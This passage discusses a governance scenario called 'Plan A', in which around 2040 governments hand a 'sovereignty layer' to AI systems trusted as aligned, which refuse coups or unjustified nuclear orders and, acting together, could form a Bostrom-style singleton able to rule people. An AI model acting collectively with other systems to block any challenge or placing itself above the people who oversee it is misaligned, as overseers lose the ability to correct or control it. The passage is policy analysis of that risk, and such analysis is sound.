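Plan A treats this kind of restraint between people as temporary. Around 2040 in its scenario, governments hand what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems that they are very certain are aligned. Presidents still make everyday policy, but if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI refuses. If each country's AI guarded only that country's weapons, there would still be several powers. If the systems acted together, they could stop any challenge to the arrangement, and the world would have a singleton in Bostrom's sense. People would then be relying on AI that could rule them but didn't want to, and they would have to be right about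 that before handing over power. Kokotajlo says that governments could wait if they weren't sure, but they would then have to maintain the deal for longer than planned, while the number of chips grew every year.
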